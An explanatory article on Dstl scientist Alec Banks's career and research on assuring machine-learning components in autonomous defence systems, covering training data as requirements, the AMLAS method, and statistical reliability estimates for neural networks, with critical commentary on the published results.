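# Alec Banks: a Dstl scientist's career in assuring machine learning and autonomous systems

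## Who is Alec Banks, and how did Banks come to work on autonomy?

Alec Banks is a senior principal scientist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, and has led its research on the assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. This research is about how engineers and regulators can justify trusting a machine whose behaviour no programmer specified in advance. An Alec Banks of the Royal Air Force published papers from 2007 onwards on guiding drones with methods that imitate swarms. He is probably the same person, though no public biography connects the two.

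### Dstl and the problem of assurance

Dstl covers a wide range of defence and security science. Its *The Science Inside 2021* (2021) lists capability areas ranging from weapons and space to the human and social sciences. Banks's subject spans two of them, AI and data science, and robotics and autonomous systems. Much of the underlying technology is civilian in origin. According to Dstl's *Autonomy programme*, the laboratory concentrates on what is specific to the military environment, works with technology that others developed for other purposes, and shares its research for wider use. It has contracted L3Harris to develop an uncrewed marine platform, and it also looks for ways to counter hostile drones.

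An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a goal with little or no human direction while it operates. For example, a drone is autonomous if it receives only a search area and then plans and changes its own route, but not if a remote pilot makes those choices.

Many such machines depend on machine learning, in which developers build software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its behaviour step by step. To build a program that recognises mines in sonar images, for example, a developer collects images labelled with the right answers (the training data), and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Most of Banks's later work concerns neural networks, in which these numbers are the strengths of the connections between layers of simple arithmetic units.

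Assurance means producing justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as it should. In its short guide *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (copyright 2021), Dstl said that lack of confidence was a big reason why autonomous vehicles were not yet a routine sight on the roads. People most wanted to know whether a system would stay safe in unexpected or unusual situations. Dstl wrote the guide for the people it works with, and in it set out to find ways of generating confidence and of describing how much of it there is. The second task matters because a commander cannot weigh a bare statement that a vehicle is safe against the risks of a particular mission.

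Engineers usually justify their confidence in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) presents its safety case in a graphical form called Goal Structuring Notation. The engineer puts the main claim at the top, for instance that a network is sufficiently safe, and states the strategy for breaking it into smaller claims, until each rests on a piece of evidence such as a test result or a formal proof. Assumptions and context appear beside the claims that depend on them, so a sceptical reader can look for the step that fails. The conclusion applies only to the stated setting, so a case for an underwater vehicle that surveys a sheltered harbour does not cover the same vehicle under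 ice.

For conventional software, much of the evidence comes from tracing. Engineers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as sound an alarm when an aircraft descends below a certain height with its wheels up. They refine these into low-level requirements, which specify the heights, sensor readings and timings in enough detail for programmers to write the code. Every piece of code is then linked to a requirement, and every requirement to its tests. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction and find faults such as code that meets no requirement or a requirement that no code fulfils.

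A learned component breaks this chain in the middle. Nobody can tell a programmer exactly what separates a mine from a boulder in every possible sonar image, which is the usual reason for using machine learning. Training examples therefore have to replace the detailed requirements. The trained network stores what it has learned as numbers, none of which corresponds to a sentence in a specification. Zhao and colleagues judged that learning from a dataset only partly makes up for the missing traceability, because a dataset is at best an incomplete description of the problem. The network is also a "black box" to its human operators, who cannot easily predict what it will do with new data. Banks had discussed the role of training data in this chain a year earlier, in a 2019 paper with Rob Ashmore of Dstl.

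Testing the finished product is not enough to fill the gap. In a conversation with Banks on the blog of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, Ashmore said that neural networks typically have discontinuities, where a small change in input abruptly changes the output. Each is a potential edge case, and Ashmore said that finding them all is likely to be impossible. The suggested remedy was a robust architecture, in which the rest of the system can cope when the learned part goes wrong.

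Formal verification can support a narrower claim, that a network's answer stays correct when one particular input changes slightly. Zhao and colleagues warned that such claims are not enough by themselves to justify the safety of a whole system. Some parts of the problem are less difficult. Ashmore thought the development process, including data management, software frameworks and computing hardware, was reasonably well understood, with a growing body of standards and guidance to draw on.

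### Posts at Dstl

Four undated public notices describe Banks's position at Dstl, though the contents of two give some indication of their dates. In a webinar notice, the IET introduced Dr Alec Banks as senior principal scientist in Dstl's Cyber and Information Systems Division. The webinar opened a series on functional safety (the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronic and software controls working correctly) in autonomous and self-learning control systems. The other speakers came from Volocopter, a developer of electric air taxis, and Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving transport. The notice also lists Banks as a chartered engineer, a fellow of the IET and a member of the British Computer Society.

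The blog conversation with Ashmore gives Banks a different title, Dstl Research Lead for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. The post is also undated, but the IET said the conversation took place "last summer" and connected it with a paper from its working group on AI in functional safety. If that paper is the guide the IET published on the subject in 2024, the post probably dates from late 2024 or 2025. By then Ashmore was chief technologist for software on the Future Combat Air System, a British military aircraft programme. Banks asked the questions, including how to maintain current levels of technical assurance when AI can behave unpredictably and its design is sometimes opaque.

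In *Safe use of AI on the edge*, an article for the IET about the same guide, Lenton described Banks as a contributor to the guide and a senior principal scientist in Dstl's Advanced & Dependable Autonomy Team. The article announces a webinar for 18 September 2024, so it must have appeared before then. *Alec Banks*, the current profile at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, is undated. It gives the same grade and lists advanced and dependable autonomy and system safety as research interests. The first interest matches the team's name so closely that Banks was probably still in the team, or had only recently left it, when the profile went up.

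These four notices could describe one long appointment in different terms or, equally, a move from one part of the laboratory to another, so they shouldn't be read as four successive jobs. "Senior principal scientist", which appears in three of them, is a grade. A team can sit inside a division, and a research lead can work in either. None of the notices gives the year Banks joined Dstl, and the RUSI profile mentions no change of post in 2025 or 2026.

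Banks held a fellowship at the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a research programme at the University of York. The university's *AAIP Programme Fellows* lists both Banks and Ashmore. The fellowship partly supported Banks's contribution to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), according to the paper's acknowledgements. The main Dstl funding for the paper came through a project on safety arguments for underwater vehicles that use machine learning.

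Alec Banks could be confused with Andrew Banks, a technical specialist at the software-tools company LDRA who also works on safety-related software and takes part in IET and Safety-Critical Systems Club activities. Electronic Design's *Andrew Banks* describes a career in embedded software and coding standards unconnected to Dstl.

### The papers from Boscombe Down

In 2007 an Alec Banks was working at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, in the Royal Air Force team that maintained the software of the Tornado combat aircraft. Banks, Vincent and Anyakoha (2007), in *A review of particle swarm optimization. Part I*, surveyed a search method in which many simple agents, or particles, move through a space of possible solutions and share the best ones they find. The method grew out of computer animation, where programmers had made artificial birds flock by giving each a few simple rules. At every step,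 a particle at position x changes its velocity from v to v + φ₁β₁(p − x) + φ₂β₂(g − x) and moves by that amount, where p is the best position the particle has found and g is the best the group has found. The constants φ₁ and φ₂, both 2 in the original version, set how strongly p and g attract the particle, and the random numbers β₁ and β₂ keep the search from becoming too regular. Keeping the old velocity in the sum makes the particles spread out and explore instead of only contracting around the best solution already inside the swarm's boundary. A strong early find can still draw the whole group to a mediocre answer. The review also contains an early statement of the problem that the Dstl scientist later worked on. Banks and colleagues listed unpredictability and difficulty of validation, "due to their 'black box' nature", as the primary drawbacks of neural networks, and extended this criticism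 to nature-inspired computing in general. Swarms have a further difficulty, because the designer wants a certain behaviour from the group but can write rules only for the individual.

Banks, Vincent and Phalp (2007), in *Particle Swarm Guidance System for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, then applied the method to drones that cooperate to protect a wide area against airborne attack, with deliberately non-deterministic navigation. They had to compensate for the method's weakness in changing environments, since a remembered best position soon goes out of date when attackers move. Banks moved further from optimisation in his doctoral thesis at Bournemouth University, where all three co-authors on these two papers were based. Banks (2009), in *A Nature inspired guidance system for unmanned autonomous vehicles*, objected that swarm methods often rely on a well-defined measure of how good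 each position is, which a vehicle looking for a hidden target may not have. He drew instead on the ways animals search, and tested them in a two-dimensional computer model against random search and the usual systematic patterns, such as grids and spirals. The targets ranged from stationary ones to ones moving at twice the speed of the searchers, and some followed fixed rules while others wandered at random or moved like animals. Across this range, natural strategies could outperform both random and systematic search, and they did best where the relation between searcher and target resembled the one in which the animal behaviour had evolved. In a second set of experiments, where the target was hidden after detection, natural strategies could also raise the chance of finding it again. The thesis describes itself as exploratory, and its results, which come from simulated points on a plane,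 concern how well a vehicle searches and have little bearing on how to certify it.

The RAF author may be the Dstl scientist, but the evidence is circumstantial. They share a name and a field, autonomous vehicles for defence, and Boscombe Down is a few miles from Dstl's headquarters at Porton Down. A doctorate in 2009 would account for the "Dr" in the IET notices. The thesis record gives the author only as "Banks, A." and mentions neither the RAF nor Dstl (the deposited file bears the name "Alex_Banks"), but its university, subject and date fit the RAF author well. However, neither the IET notices nor the RUSI profile mentions the air force or Bournemouth. Both bodies of work raise concerns about black boxes, but this is weak evidence because such concerns about neural networks were common long before 2007. If they are the same person, Banks moved to Dstl between the RAF papers of 2007 and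 the 2019 paper with Ashmore, and went from maintaining software for a crewed combat aircraft to researching vehicles that navigate autonomously, and then to studying what evidence would justify letting them do so.

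## What did Banks and Rob Ashmore argue about training data?

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), Banks and Ashmore argued that training data does the same job in a learned component as detailed requirements do in ordinary software. Anyone who claims that the component behaves correctly therefore has to show that the data expresses the right requirements. The paper appeared in the proceedings of SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It is a short position paper that lists nine things to check in the data and includes one invented example but no experiment. The Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, but the paper does not represent the ministry's policy.

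Ashmore had worked on the subject for some years and had raised the problem of the missing low-level requirements in a 2017 paper with Elizabeth Lennon. Later in 2019, in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson divided the life of a machine learning component into four stages: managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it in a larger system. They surveyed the evidence engineers can gather at each stage and listed the open problems, including eleven in data management. They too described the data as encoding the requirements. By October 2024 Ashmore held the Future Combat Air System post and was a Dstl Fellow for critical software, according to Aerospace Innovations' *Secure Software and Cybersecurity Advances Take Centre Stage at HISC* (2024).

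### Why data can stand in for requirements

In *The importance of intent*, a 2019 University of York blog post, Ashmore used an aircraft to show how easily a requirement can lose its intent as engineers refine it. In his example, the engine's thrust reversers should work only while the aircraft is on the ground. A programmer cannot code "on the ground" directly, so engineers might define it as a signal from both switches that detect weight on the main wheels, but this definition fails if one switch is damaged. They could instead accept a signal from one switch if its wheel is also spinning, but then they have to consider crosswinds, which can put the weight on one side, and wet runways, where a wheel may slide without spinning. With each revision, the engineers are trying to preserve the intent of the original requirement.

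Banks and Ashmore asked how far machine learning allows this kind of discipline. They used the "4+1" principles, which Hawkins, Habli and Kelly had distilled from software safety standards in 2013. Under these principles, engineers must:

1. identify the safety requirements of the whole system;
2. maintain the intent of those requirements while breaking them down;
3. demonstrate that the finished software satisfies them;
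4. identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the software introduces.

The "+1" is that confidence in the software's behaviour should be proportionate to its contribution to the risk of the system.

Banks and Ashmore judged that current practice could adequately satisfy only the identification of system requirements and the "+1", proportionate confidence. Engineers can identify what the whole aircraft or vehicle must do, whatever technology they later choose. But they cannot write a network's exact behaviour into low-level requirements, so they cannot show that breaking down the system requirements preserved their intent. Nor can they fully assure the behaviour through verification, or predict it well enough to find the hazards it might introduce. Banks and Ashmore give no separate reason for passing the "+1", which is the more doubtful of the two. If engineers cannot fully verify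 the software or foresee its hazards, it is hard to see where proportionate confidence would come from. Perhaps Banks and Ashmore meant only that engineers can still decide how much confidence a component needs.

Engineers can also contain a network by surrounding it with monitors and alternative controls. Banks and Ashmore accepted that this might resolve some of the difficulties, but warned that it could cancel the benefits of using machine learning. Ashmore was less reserved about containment in guidance written for York, and he recommended a tolerant architecture in the later conversation with Banks. In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson wrote that it is typically unreasonable to expect learned models to be as reliable as traditional components.

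The 2019 paper concentrates on the step from high-level to low-level requirements. Programmers can write the learning algorithm from ordinary requirements, but the trained network's behaviour is harder to specify. Banks and Ashmore noted that if engineers could specify that behaviour exactly, machine learning would arguably be inappropriate for a safety-related task. They reasoned that the training data determines what the network does, so they treated the data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements.

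The analogy between training data and low-level requirements is useful but incomplete, because data alone does not determine a model's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore acknowledged that the learning algorithm and the structure of the network also affect it. Randomness in training has an effect too. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example in which developers train many candidate models, all different because of this randomness, and then choose among several that meet the safety requirements. Two programmers may also write different code from the same low-level requirements, but a reviewer can read in those requirements what both programs must do with any input, whereas a set of examples gives the right answer only for those examples.

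### Seven checks and nine areas of confidence

To find out what good data would have to be like, Banks and Ashmore started from DO-178C, a safety standard for aircraft software that the aviation standards body RTCA issued in 2011. Under this standard, reviewers check that low-level requirements are:

- compliant with the high-level requirements;
- accurate and consistent;
- compatible with the target computer, on which the software will run;
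- verifiable;
- in conformity with standards;
- traceable;
- algorithmically correct.

Some of these checks are hard to apply to a collection of sensor readings. Banks and Ashmore therefore derived nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data, and tabulated which traditional checks each area covers. The table below adds a final column showing how that coverage would change if an engineer removed the area and kept the other eight.

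| Area of confidence in the data | Traditional checks it covers | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceable; algorithmically correct | Nothing covers traceability |
| Does not contain bias | Algorithmically correct | All seven checks still covered |
| Is sufficient | Compliant with high-level requirements | All seven checks still covered |
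| Is syntactically and semantically correct | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct | All seven checks still covered |
| Addresses normal and robustness behaviours | Compliant with high-level requirements | All seven checks still covered |
| Is self-consistent | Accurate and consistent | All seven checks still covered |
| Conforms to standards | Conforms to standards | Nothing covers conformity to standards |
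| Is compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer | Nothing covers compatibility |
| Is verifiable | Verifiable | Nothing covers verifiability |

"Robustness" here means acceptable behaviour under abnormal conditions, such as a failed sensor. The term usually has a narrower meaning in tests of neural networks, where it concerns small changes to the input.

### A drone that must detect its own landing

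The paper's example is a fictional medium-sized drone that must detect that it has landed on an unprepared strip. The usual weight-on-wheels switch is not technically feasible on such ground, so the design uses a neural network with four inputs: vertical and horizontal acceleration from the inertial navigation system, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed from the air data computer. The network assigns the readings to one of four classes: in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The high-level requirement specifies only this classification. Nobody writes down how strong a jolt counts as a touchdown, so the network has to learn this from labelled recordings.

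The recordings come from a suitable light aircraft landing on various surfaces in a range of conditions. Because flights are expensive and crews are unlikely to make many landings with systems deliberately set to fail, a generative tool adds artificial examples based on the recorded ones. Banks and Ashmore thought it straightforward to relate real recordings to the intent of the requirement, apart from unusual outliers, but expected engineers to need detailed knowledge of both the drone and the tool to do this for artificial landings. The first claim seems optimistic if the light aircraft is a stand-in for the drone, because aircraft with different weights and undercarriages would jolt differently on landing.

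Bias can enter because the recording flights cover only some of the weather the drone will face, and the generative tool can then amplify that bias. Sufficiency depends partly on the number of examples, but Banks and Ashmore were also concerned with their diversity. If engineers find that certain conditions are sparse in the data, they may have to restrict where the drone operates until they can collect more. Simple tools can check the syntax of the data, such as its structure and ranges. Semantic checks are harder and include tests for places where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and for data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small fraction of the training examples.

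The altimeter could also fail and read 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. Banks and Ashmore considered it reasonable to expect one input to fail at any given time, so the training data should include landings like this one. They considered it unreasonable to expect three inputs to fail at once, and did not discuss two. In their design, however, both accelerations come from the same navigation system, so a single fault there could remove half of the inputs. The survey by Ashmore and colleagues includes a way to catch such cases by systematically examining the system's architecture for failures that could affect what the model receives. The survey also separates these failures from the effects of the environment, so a cracked camera lens counts as a failure and a fly on the lens as an environmental effect.

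A very smooth landing in wet conditions can be hard to classify even when no sensor has failed. Spurious reflections may make the altimeter read high, and the accelerometers barely register the touchdown. The readings then look like flight, although the correct label is "landing". Airspeed is the only other input that might distinguish the two, and it may not change much at touchdown. If the data also contains a stretch of real flight with the same readings, no learning algorithm can classify both correctly from these four inputs. Banks and Ashmore concluded that engineers might have to redesign the system, perhaps by adding a sensor. This is the most persuasive part of the example, because inspecting the data reveals a design fault that more training would not fix.

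Banks and Ashmore suggested finding such contradictions by looking for examples that have the same label but very different distributions. This would probably pick out the wet landing, but it would also pick out legitimate variety, such as a hard landing on rough ground, so somebody who understands the aircraft would still have to examine the results.

### Are all nine areas necessary?

Banks and Ashmore observed that each of the seven traditional checks is covered by at least one of their areas, and took this to suggest that the areas are necessary. But full coverage would support the claim that the areas are sufficient to replace the checks, not that they are necessary. An area is necessary only if some check would go uncovered without it, and this is true of only four: intent, conformity to standards, compatibility with the target computer and verifiability.

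An engineer could remove any one of the other five areas and still cover all seven checks. On this reckoning, up to three could be removed together: freedom from bias, either sufficiency or the coverage of normal and robustness behaviours, and either correctness or self-consistency. The remaining six areas would be enough. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, Banks and Ashmore count the intent of the high-level requirements towards traceability and algorithmic correctness, but not towards compliance with those requirements. If they had counted it towards compliance too, five areas would be enough.

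Engineers still need to consider bias, because a network trained only on dry landings could be dangerous on a wet strip whatever the table shows. An entry in the table may mean that an area contributes to a check without fully satisfying it, so one check might need several areas. But the paper does not state how much each area contributes. Its conclusion that any assurance claim about requirements must address all nine areas "as a bare minimum" therefore has to rest on engineering judgement about each area, which the landing example partly supports.

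Banks and Ashmore said their list of areas might be incomplete. They named other matters that affect confidence in a design, including the source of the data, control over it and how well investigators could audit it afterwards. They had not tried the areas on a real system, and they invited others to test and develop them.

Verifiability is the least developed area. Banks and Ashmore treated verifiability, standards and the target computer as unchanged from traditional software, and left all three out of the landing example. Yet they conceded that direct verification of a learned component might not be possible, and difficulty with verification was one of their reasons for thinking that machine learning falls short of the 4+1 principles. They did not discuss a separate set of test data, without which a network that had only memorised its training examples could appear to satisfy its requirements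 perfectly. The survey by Ashmore and colleagues includes a verification set that is produced independently of the training data and that an independent team can use.

### AMLAS and the research of 2025

York researchers developed Ashmore's side of this work into a full method. The survey by Ashmore and colleagues reduced the desirable properties of data to four: relevance to the setting in which the system will operate, complete coverage of that setting, balance between classes and features, and accurate measurements and labels. In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues built these properties into reusable templates for safety arguments in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The method that followed, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety claim to deploying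 the component. Engineers produce part of the safety case at each stage.

In AMLAS the data still encodes requirements, but engineers write explicit requirements for the machine learning before they collect the data. Paterson and colleagues illustrated this with a car that must recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The engineers translate these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection, which the detector must meet across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

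They write requirements for the data only after that. One requires the images to represent every viable combination of those conditions, of which there are up to 1,728. Another requires the signs to be ones found on British roads. In the example, the images came from Germany, so the engineers had to remove irrelevant signs. They also added synthetic images because too few of the originals showed heavy rain. A reviewer can check a dataset against requirements like these much more easily than against the instruction that it be "sufficient", which the landing example doesn't define with a number of flights or a tolerable error rate.

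The method also handles some of the nine areas at a more suitable stage. Compatibility with the target computer is an awkward requirement for data, since the computer runs the trained network. Paterson and colleagues dealt with it at deployment, when a lighter version of the software may store the network's numbers less precisely and engineers repeat the verification on the final hardware. AMLAS has also had more practical use than the nine areas. Researchers have applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system and to satellite detection of wildfires, among others. But its developers still list how to justify their data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question, which is close to the gap in the 2019 table.

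Other recent work has focused on the requirements that come before the data. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found that little research had tried to derive such requirements systematically and link them to those of the whole system. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, then tried to do this for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a US highway. They started from a permitted failure probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour and worked down to the network that detects lane markings. The requirements for this network include a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995.

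One step in their reasoning is loose. A calculation about errors that persist from frame to frame gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but they settled on 0.889 after considering protections elsewhere in the system and the validation results. The case study leaves requirements for the dataset, which is roughly where Banks and Ashmore's argument starts, to future work.

Neither Paterson and colleagues nor Shahbeigi and colleagues cite the 2019 paper. The AMLAS developers credit the survey that Ashmore co-wrote as their initial basis, and the only work by Banks in their references is the later paper on reliability and safety arguments. The survey cites nothing by Banks. The idea that data encodes requirements has lasted, but it most likely reached AMLAS through Ashmore's work with York. The 2019 paper and AMLAS also share an older source, the 4+1 principles, which Hawkins and Habli helped to formulate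 before they helped to develop AMLAS.

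## How did Banks and university colleagues try to measure the reliability of neural networks?

Knowing that a network was trained on good data is not enough to predict how often it will fail. From 2020 Banks worked on this problem with university researchers, chiefly Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, and with James Sharp and Victoria Cox of Dstl. They wanted to estimate the probability that a network gives a wrong answer to the next input it receives in use, and to state how much confidence in that estimate the evidence justifies. Their papers present the methods as joint work, so it is unclear which ideas were Banks's.

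### Why testing alone takes so long

Suppose an engineer knows only that a system has passed n trials without failing. If it fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a certain limit, the engineer needs so many trials that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

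(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This gives 2,995 trials for a limit of one failure in 1,000 uses, and 299,572 for a limit of one in 100,000. A single failure during the trials raises the first figure to about 4,700.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Engineers describe that use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates its importance with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed there each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. The trials should also be independent of one another. Successive frames from a vehicle's camera are nearly identical,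 so 2,000 of them may contain much less information than 2,000 separate encounters.

### The 2020 safety framework

In the 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues tried to give engineers credit for evidence gathered before a system enters service. They measured reliability by the network's generalisation error, G:

G = Σ 1{network's answer to x is wrong} × Op(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input in use, and the term before it is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. G is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong.

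Zhao and colleagues split G into three parts to connect it with development work. The first is unavoidable error, for instance where people disagree about the correct label. The second is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network of the chosen design. The third is the gap between that best network and the one training produced. Better data collection, design and training should reduce these errors, but the researchers could not say by how much.

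They showed how formal verification might give an upper limit on G. In their example, the inputs lie along a line, and a verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each known point. If these stretches cover all but a fraction ε of the line, and all inputs are equally likely, G should be no greater than ε. But the tool may be faulty, or a nearby input may have a different correct label. The engineer therefore has some confidence θ, below 100%, that G is no greater than ε, written Pr(G ≤ ε) = θ.

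This is only partial knowledge, but ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trials begin. Engineers rarely know that much, and Zhao and colleagues warned that a conventional choice, such as treating all rates as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic. They instead used conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior consistent with the partial knowledge and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Operational data then updates the claim.

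For example, suppose development evidence gives 90% confidence that a network fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, and the target is once in 1,000. In the worst case, the 90% all sits at exactly one in 10,000, and the remaining 10% sits just above the target, where trials are least likely to expose the problem. After n trials without failure, confidence that the network meets the target p is at least:

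θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With an initial confidence θ of 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, confidence reaches 95% after 830 trials. It takes 1,731 trials if θ is 0.8 and 3,270 if θ is 0.5, which is more than the calculation with no prior evidence required, although the two kinds of confidence are not strictly the same. The reduction in trials depends heavily on θ, and Zhao and colleagues expected engineers to need expert judgement and past experience to set it.

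They listed several other open problems:

- The published theorems treat trials as independent and the failure probability as constant, which may not hold after a software update or in a new environment.
- The operational profile may change, a major difficulty for any argument from past use.
- Many critical systems have a backup channel, and it is hard to work out how reliable each channel must be, because a difficult input may defeat both.
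- Researchers had not yet proved theorems for every useful combination of prior knowledge and reliability claim.

Zhao and colleagues suggested that if the evidence is still too weak, an operator could accept the risk, restrict the system's use, and relax the restrictions as confidence grows. They had not yet applied the framework to a real system.

The framework compared developing a safety-critical network to developing conventional software that is "possibly perfect", meaning that engineers have some confidence it will never fail. Zhao and Xiaowei Huang later returned to the idea without Banks in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), written with Bensalem, Cheng and others. They thought a possibly perfect network unlikely for any real application because failures are too easy to find. They proposed a monitor that compares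 each new input with groups of past decisions and rejects inputs that resemble known mistakes, but left deriving its overall statistical guarantee to future work.

### Adding up small regions of input

Conservative Bayesian inference needs a starting estimate, and the next joint project was partly an attempt to supply one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced a reliability assessment model that divides all possible inputs into small cells. Yi Dong, Wei Huang, Banks and others extended it in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. The model's central formula is:

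λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall probability of misclassification. Suppose there are only three cells, which occur 70%, 25% and 5% of the time and have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their contributions are 0.07%, 0.25% and 1%, so the network errs on 1.32% of inputs. The rarest cell accounts for about three quarters of those errors. Ignoring the profile and averaging the three error rates would give a misleading figure of about 7%.

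The calculation has four steps:

1. **Divide the inputs.** Earlier research on image datasets had found a minimum distance between images with different correct labels. The engineer estimates this distance from the data and makes the cells small enough that each should contain only one correct label.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** A statistical method called kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every recorded input and adds the bumps together. Cells near many recorded inputs receive a high probability.
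3. **Estimate the error rate in each cell.** The engineer samples inputs from the cell and counts how often the network's answer differs from the correct label. If a cell contains recorded inputs with conflicting labels, the model cautiously assumes that the network is always wrong there.
4. **Combine the results.** The engineer adds up the products and carries the uncertainty in the individual estimates into an upper bound on λ.

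Most cells contain no recorded input, and so no known label. For these cells, the researchers treated the network's most common answer within the cell as correct, assuming that the network does better than random guessing everywhere. This is a serious weakness, because a region where the network is consistently wrong would appear to have no errors.

### What the experiments found

The researchers first tried the model on points in a square, using a dataset from a Siemens Mobility challenge and two synthetic datasets of their own. They then used two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In the later paper they also compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network fail.

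| Dataset and version | Error on ordinary test data | Average over cells, ignoring how often they occur | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, 2021 workshop paper | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 workshop paper | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |
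| MNIST, later paper, normal training | 2.35% | Plotted only | 0.047% |
| MNIST, later paper, adversarial training | 2.12% | Plotted only | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, later paper, normal training | 8.54% | Plotted only | 31.52% |
| CIFAR-10, later paper, adversarial training | 16.28% | Plotted only | 9.68% |

In the Siemens result, mistakes clustered near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common, so the estimate weighted by the profile was higher than the plain average. Adversarial training lowered the estimates for both image collections, even though it almost doubled the ordinary test error on CIFAR-10.

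The absolute numbers are less convincing. The researchers assumed that their data represented the operational profile. If so, the ordinary test error and the model estimate the same probability, yet for the sparse synthetic points the test error was almost ten times as high as the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues attributed such gaps to the robustness of the networks. Small test sets and using the network to label empty cells could also have contributed.

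The MNIST estimate also fell by a factor of 77 between the two papers. The training and test errors are identical in both, so the network was probably the same, but the researchers had changed the size of the regions and how they chose them. The later estimate is about a fiftieth of the ordinary test error. One likely reason is that they chose regions around existing images, and most MNIST images are training examples, on which the network rarely errs.

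The stated uncertainty has a problem too. For the Siemens points, both papers give an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives a bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound fits the formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

### The underwater vehicle and other case studies

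In work partly funded by Dstl's underwater-vehicle project, the team simulated a small vehicle, a customised BlueROV2, on a mission to inspect underwater equipment and return to its dock. The vehicle had to recognise its docking cage and five other objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a floating ball. The researchers trained its object detector, YOLOv3, on images from a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a model of their real wave tank.

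They first identified hazards using a standard method called HAZOP, considering what would happen if data passing between parts of the software were late, missing or wrong. A misclassified object, for example, could cause erratic navigation and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They arranged such chains of events in a fault tree, which lets engineers work backwards from a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle to a required reliability for the classifier.

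The case study could show how to assess the classifier but not whether it was safe enough, because no tolerable level of risk had been set. Dong and colleagues suggested using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but thought that a lack of historical data could prevent this, and urged the industry to collect it.

To apply the model, they compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight and sampled regions around the recorded images. They plotted the estimated failure probabilities without giving their values, and reported that adversarial training improved robustness. But the detector's average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images, and from 0.911 to 0.715 for the docking cage. A lower overall estimate of failure could therefore hide worse performance on an object the vehicle needs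 to find to complete its mission.

In tests on a physical ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.988 to 0.801 overall, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs. The researchers concluded that such training can harm reliability when it reduces ordinary accuracy too much.

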